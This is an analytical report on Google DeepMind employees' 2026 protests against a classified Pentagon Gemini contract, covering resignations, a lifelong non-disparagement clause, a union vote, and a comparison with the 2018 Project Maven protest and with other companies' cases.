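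The same month, Google moved its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access and independence and be less able to detect threats. Walker, who had defended Google's military work to the staff in April, is Alphabet's president of global affairs. Any members of the team who assess government contracts would now work in the part of the company that manages relations with governments.

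### October: Liguori and Kirsch

Liguori, the research engineer who had criticised the deal to Bloomberg in April, formally resigned on 20 October. Biddle reports that she had effectively stopped work the day after the signing became public, using sick leave and holiday. She told him that she could no longer bear to work for a company that would contribute to killing, or whose tools would make it "easier to escalate the brutality of war". She was objecting to contracts that Google had already signed, whereas other AI researchers who had resigned that autumn feared that AI might one day turn against humanity.

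Her opposition had begun with Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's contract with the Israeli government. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the power grid more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she learned more about Nimbus while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. When she came back in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking how they could do "AI for good" without even discussing Nimbus.

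Liguori asked to raise the subject at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking a rule against "aggressive language".

Like the later Pentagon contract, Nimbus left Google little control over its customer. Its terms prevented Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to Breese. Liguori had already spent months objecting to Nimbus when Google signed the Pentagon contract. She told Breese that she saw value in fighting from the inside, but was too disgusted with the company to stay.

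In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, Liguori denied that useful applications of AI could make up for harmful ones. She wrote that AI might help to cut waste and protect ecosystems in "a fantasy world", but that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would "definitely be a net evil". Her objection was broader than the one in the April letter, since Google could not have met it by leaving classified networks, or even by ending all its military work.

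Kirsch, who had publicly opposed the contract since April, also left DeepMind. By 24 October, the two departures had drawn attention to the oversight Google says it applies to its government work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

EconoTimes, citing the BBC, adds that other employees had left or were preparing to leave. Israel Wolman (2026), writing in Hebrew for the news site ynet, likewise describes a group of DeepMind staff who had resigned in protest. They considered the supervision of military uses inadequate, and employees feared that criticising the company would damage their careers.

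### A lifelong ban on criticism

Liguori took a legal risk by speaking out, because her employment agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise with no end date not to say negative things about the company. She published the agreement when she resigned. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her for her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

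DeepMind employees also challenged the clause in early November, warning that it could stop researchers from speaking about the dangers of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in the London office.

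British law bars employers from using a contract to stop a whistleblower from making a "protected disclosure", such as properly reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. But an engineer who thinks a lawful military contract is immoral may have no such wrongdoing to report. The clause therefore most threatened people who wanted to make the kind of criticism Kirsch and Liguori had made.

Google gave way within about two weeks of Liguori's resignation. An executive told its British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, Breese reports. Google also said it would ease the terms for new employees. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December it was also considering amending existing contracts. An amendment would protect former staff better than an executive's assurance, which a later executive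 could withdraw.

This was a clear success for the protesters, although it changed nothing in the Pentagon contract. The clause also makes it harder to judge how many people left because of that contract, because anyone who resigned over it between April and November had a legal reason to keep quiet. But employees told Nolan that many of those leaving DeepMind were attracted by shares in rival laboratories that were about to go public, so silent departures were not necessarily protests.

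### The union vote

In November, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit staff at its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The agreement let Prospect look for members but did not require Google to negotiate with it.

Staff continued to petition, though not only about military work. *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) reported on 25 November that more than 500 employees wanted schools to be able to switch off AI features without losing access to Google Search.

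At the start of December, DeepMind's London staff were about to vote on the union. The bargaining unit had grown to 1,200 people, and the union would win if more of them voted for it than against it, according to Steinhorn. The organisers hoped that more than half would vote. If 601 people voted and 301 were in favour, the union would win recognition with the votes of about a quarter of the unit. That result would not show that most of DeepMind's staff opposed its military work.

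The organisers still wanted employees to be able to refuse certain projects for ethical reasons. They told Steinhorn they were particularly concerned about technology that let armed forces automate killing without restraint, or that governments could use for surveillance. Google's legal position was that the union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies its members worked on. If Google is right, the union could win the vote and still be legally unable to make the company discuss its Pentagon work.

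The union could try to pressure Google in other ways. Reports in May had mentioned protests and "research strikes" as possible next steps. Liguori, who took part in the union campaign before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies making them could not withstand a strike. She added that she was not saying one was close.

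## Why staff protest changed Google's decision in 2018 and not in 2026

Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 about two months after its employees' letter reached the press. In 2026 it signed the classified contract on the day of the letter. The 2018 protest changed a decision, but by 2021 Google was ready to bid for Pentagon work again.

### The two cases side by side

The 2018 protest involved a far larger share of the company's staff. Alphabet (2018) reported 85,050 employees at the end of March that year, so the nearly 5,000 people who eventually signed the Maven letter made up about 5.9% of the workforce. Alphabet (2026) reported 194,668 employees at the end of March 2026. The 600 signatures delivered on 27 April equalled 0.3% of that number, and the roughly 1,000 collected by 4 May equalled 0.5%.

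Most of those 194,668 people did not work on Gemini, so the AI staff are a better base for 2026. About two-fifths of the early signatories worked in Google's AI division, which would be 240 of the 600 at delivery and, if the proportion held, 400 of the 1,000 a week later. *Google DeepMind*, Woo's (2025) organisation chart for The Information, gives the laboratory 5,600 employees in September 2025. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates 4,013 for March 2026. On these figures, between 4% and 6% of DeepMind had signed at delivery and between 7% and 10% a week later.

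That is close to the share of all Google staff who opposed Maven. The comparison is rough, because nobody has published how many of the 2018 signatories worked on AI, but it suggests that the 2026 protest was weak across Google as a whole and considerably stronger among the people who build its models.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 5,000 | More than 600 on the day, about 1,000 a week later |
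| Share of Alphabet's staff | 5.9% | 0.3%, then 0.5% |
| Value | About $9 million at first | Up to $200 million for the whole agreement; classified part unknown |
| Time from public letter to decision | About two months | Hours |
| Google's choice | Whether to seek another contract | Whether to extend an existing one to classified work |
| Rival suppliers | Others took over when Google left | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
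| Government pressure | No known threat | Anthropic blacklisted for refusing |
| Google's AI Principles | None until after the protest | No ban on weapons or surveillance since February 2025 |

Neither contract mattered much to Google's income. Press reports in 2018 put Maven at about $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that Google expected it to grow far larger. At its first-quarter revenue rates, Alphabet took in $9 million in under 40 minutes in 2018 and $200 million in about four hours in 2026. But the business that such contracts might lead to had become more important by 2026. Google Cloud's operating profit in the first quarter of that year was $6.6 billion, three times that of a year earlier and about a sixth of Alphabet's total.

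Turner's petition to Dean began circulating on 26 February, 60 days before Google signed. The Maven protesters had roughly as long between the publication of their letter and Greene's announcement, so the shortage of time in April explains less than it seems to. A bigger difference is that the Maven protesters spent those weeks arguing in the open about a contract that Google had acknowledged, while many employees in 2026 did not know there was anything to argue about.

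Rival suppliers do not fully explain the difference either. Google left Maven in 2018 even though others could continue the project, and Palantir and other companies took over its work. By April 2026, however, refusing the classified work would have set Google apart from OpenAI and xAI and grouped it with Anthropic, which the Pentagon was punishing.

Google's own rules also gave the staff less to appeal to. In 2018 they could cite the motto "don't be evil" and ask the company to write down what it meant. By 2026 all that remained was a requirement to weigh benefits against risks, so protesters could not point to a clear breach.

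### Layoffs, closed forums and fear

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened technology workers while companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. The DeepMind researcher in the same article agreed that automation and shrinking workforces had made it harder for staff to push back.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 8,949 more employees in March 2026 than a year earlier, a rise of 4.8%. A growing company can still dismiss people in some departments, and layoffs elsewhere can frighten people whose own jobs are safe. But DeepMind had more than doubled in size in two years by Woo's count, and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) compares the market for leading AI researchers to a professional sports draft. Researchers in that market could resign and find other work. The job market more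 plausibly explains why ordinary software engineers, including many in Google Cloud, were cautious.

The engineer's other explanation was that Google had learned from Maven and made it harder for staff to organise. It shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network, where an employee's post had first alerted most of the staff to Maven. Kowitt described tens of thousands of internal message boards and lists in 2019, when Google had already begun to require a trained moderator for every online group. The weekly company-wide meeting had also become less useful to activists. In August 2018 someone leaked a meeting to a New York Times reporter while it was taking place, and a former engineer told Kowitt that nothing of interest would be said there again.

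The events of 2026 partly support this explanation. Some people at DeepMind had not heard of the April letter. Yet Turner's petition drew about 250 signatures in a day or two without the old forums. Losing the forums probably made the protest smaller and slower, but it cannot explain why Google's leaders, who certainly knew about the letter, disregarded it.

Fear of dismissal is harder to measure. In April 2019 Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who had helped to lead a walkout of 20,000 employees over sexual harassment, accused Google of retaliating against them, which Google denied. About 10,000 employees watched a staff meeting on the subject, live or on video (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Employees Call for ‘May 1 Day of Action’*). Google's firing of about 50 people after the 2024 sit-ins gave employees a stronger reason to worry. About a third of the April 2026 signatories kept their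 names private, so many were evidently afraid, but nobody can count those who were too afraid to sign.

### What the law protects

These fears had some legal basis. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. It excludes supervisors, and so probably many of the directors and vice-presidents who signed the April letter. It also doesn't clearly cover a protest about what a customer does with the company's product. An engineer assigned to the Pentagon contract could argue that the assignment was a working condition, but someone working on Search would find that argument much harder to make. Outside such protections, most private employers can dismiss a person for almost any reason.

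Google's activists have made a similar distinction. Kowitt reports that when a group of them spoke to Wired about harassment in January 2018, they told colleagues that labour law protected their right to discuss working conditions. They still thought it wrong to leak information about products. Maven and the Gemini contract were both closer to product matters than to working conditions.

British employees have more protection. Once they qualify, their employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them, and the Equality Act 2010 protects some philosophical beliefs, which might include sincere pacifism. The employer may still be able to discipline employees for how they act on a belief. Strikes are also risky, because a union is protected from lawsuits only if the strike concerns a "trade dispute" over matters such as pay, conditions or dismissals. A research strike purely to end a military contract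 would probably not count as one.

The law was much the same in 2018, so it cannot explain why Google changed its decision then and not in 2026, but it helps explain why employees who had seen the 2024 firings might hesitate to protest.

### How much the threat to Anthropic mattered

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was the most obvious new pressure on Google in 2026. It showed that the Pentagon would try to damage a supplier's whole business over two clauses, whereas in 2018 Google could give up Maven and lose little more than future orders.

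However, Google had been moving back towards military work for years before the threat. By 26 February 2026, the day before the government blacklisted Anthropic, the press was already reporting that Google was close to accepting "all lawful use". The threat was therefore probably not why Google wanted to sign. It may have affected the terms, since Google gave up the binding limits it had reportedly proposed, but the company has not said why it gave them up.

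### Why AI workers had leverage

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried to explain the successes of 2018 by reviewing six years of campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers. He concluded that the campaigns had succeeded because the participants shared a strong culture and because companies were competing for too few skilled people. He defined bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

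Belfield took five sources of that power from research on labour relations: the company's product, the rules of bargaining, how the company makes its goods, the state of the economy, and the workers' commitment to acting together. He thought most of them favoured AI workers in 2020. The exception was the rules of bargaining, because few AI workers had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

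Two of the five had changed by 2026 in ways he had considered. He argued that Google was more exposed to public opinion than Palantir because it depended on ordinary users, while Palantir sold to a few large clients. Google still depends on those users, but its cloud business has given it more large clients to please. He also warned that workers would lose power if companies moved from research to deploying existing technology. Maven required Google's engineers to build custom software, so they could obstruct the project by refusing to work on it. The Pentagon's 2026 contract was for a model the staff had already trained. A strike might have delayed the next Gemini, but Google could have delivered the current one with a few willing engineers.

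The workers' commitment may have weakened too. Belfield asked whether newcomers to a larger field would share the outlook of people who had attended the same small conferences for years. At least 3,100 of DeepMind's 5,600 employees in 2025 had arrived in the previous two years, by transfer or recruitment, according to Woo's figures. Few of them can have been there when the company's founders signed the weapons pledge. The newcomers did not necessarily care less, and the share who signed the April letter suggests that many cared a lot.

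In an appendix, Belfield treats the dispute as a game between employees, managers and the government. If all three must agree before anything changes, each has a veto. He thought managers and officials had wrongly believed in 2018 that they were the only players. This was true in 2026, and managers and officials behaved accordingly. Google could sign an agreement without asking its staff to build anything new, so employees could no longer block the change by disagreeing.

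This explanation fits both cases well, but it is easy to fit five factors to an outcome that has already happened. Belfield did not weight the factors or make a firm prediction. He said only that future success was uncertain and would depend mainly on the supply of talent and the unity of the field. The researchers lost in 2026 even though the supply of talent still favoured them.

### A few irreplaceable people

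Turner had approached Dean because he thought power at an AI company belongs to the few researchers it cannot replace. He preferred one such person to a group. If ten people threatened to leave together, he reasoned, Pichai could offer some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million, and the rest would lose confidence in one another.

Hassabis made a similar point in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said that "researchers individually have a lot of power". Pichai's account of Maven supports this view, since he said he had listened to the people who were actually building AI. The amicus brief that Dean and a few other researchers signed also added to the Pentagon's doubts about Google. Hundreds of signatures failed to stop the contract, as Turner had expected.

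His theory that one star employee could have stopped the contract remains untested, because nobody outside Google knows whether Dean, or anyone of similar standing, threatened to resign over it. Dean gave a different reason when he left in August. He told The New York Times, according to Axios, that he would have more freedom outside a public company to pursue scientific discoveries that might not serve the company's financial interests.

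The 2026 departures also show a limit to this kind of power. Google lost Noam Shazeer and John Jumper in June and Dean in August, and it kept the Pentagon contract. None of the three is known to have offered to stay if Google cancelled the contract, so their exits do not refute Turner. But Google was already used to losing famous researchers to better offers. A resignation puts pressure on a particular decision only if the person says beforehand what would make them stay, and the people best placed to do that also have the most to lose.

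### What surveys found

Surveys of AI professionals suggest that the protesters have never spoken for the whole field. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020, and 160 replied. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38% of them felt positive about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

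The answers depended heavily on the purpose of the work. Aiken and her colleagues gave each respondent one of five imaginary contracts and asked whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about using AI to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing. Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle, eight (42%) were willing. The groups were small, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant across the experiment.

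Under the Gemini contract, an engineer willing to help with disaster relief but not with targeting could not help with one without helping with the other.

Aiken and colleagues also asked what people would do if their employer bid for the imaginary contract. The most common answers were to express interest in joining the project (36%), to do nothing (24%) and to avoid working on it (20%). The least common were to resign, speak out publicly or join a public protest. So even before the 2024 firings, most of those who disliked a military project would have quietly stayed away from it. A short list of signatures is therefore consistent with much wider unease, but doesn't prove it.

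A larger survey, by the research organisation RAND in 2021, received 1,178 responses from software engineers who had attended leading universities or worked at Silicon Valley companies or defence contractors. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. Only 1.1% of the people RAND approached replied. CSET's own survey had a response rate of 4% according to its original report and 1.4% according to that later paper. At any of these rates, the people who answered may differ from the great majority who did not.

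Both surveys predate the current models and the dispute over Anthropic, and there seems to be no comparable survey of AI professionals from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults in February 2026. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that a majority supported letting companies restrict how others use their AI. Many Americans might therefore have supported the Google staff's cause, but the poll does not show how many of the staff's colleagues did.

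### OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The best example of successful pressure in 2026 is OpenAI, which changed its Pentagon agreement within three days. Altman had told his staff on 26 February that the company would seek the same limits as Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). When OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" the next day, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Critics could hold Altman to his promise, and customers could easily switch to Claude.

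The number of signatures had little to do with the change in outcome. In early March, the open letter supporting Anthropic had 691 signatures from Google and 96 from OpenAI, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. OpenAI still revised its terms, while Google later accepted weaker ones. Google's contract attracted much less public attention, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought the company was hoping that "people have moved on".

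Microsoft kept its bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in 2018 although employees asked it to withdraw, and won the contract the following year. More recently, however, the staff campaign No Azure for Apartheid helped force Microsoft to reduce its ties with the Israeli military, according to *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026). Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia openly support such campaigns. Journalists had also reported that Microsoft was storing large amounts of surveillance data about Palestinians for an Israeli army unit, so it's difficult to separate the effect of the protest from that of the reporting. The two probably reinforced each other, since the journalists had identified a specific use that Microsoft had to defend.

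Amazon's workers have had less success opposing government contracts. In 2018 they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the US government. Amazon has never been as reluctant as Google to work for the military. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft urged all three companies to reject the Pentagon's demands. By 1 May all three had agreements for classified networks.

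### What the protest of 2026 did achieve

The protest's clearest effect on the negotiations was to make some Pentagon officials hesitate about Google in March, though any delay was short. Their concern gave Google a practical reason to take its staff seriously, but it could also have encouraged its leaders to prove that they would not back out again.

There is no good evidence that the staff improved the contract. Google's leaders knew about the staff's objections when they negotiated, and those objections may have contributed to the sentence discouraging mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Anthropic's dispute had made both subjects unavoidable, so Google might have asked for such a sentence without any protest.

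Employees had more success against the lifelong ban on criticising Google, but that concession cost the company little money and did not require it to refuse a government. The ban was also hard to defend publicly, especially for a laboratory that wanted people to trust its researchers' warnings about AI.
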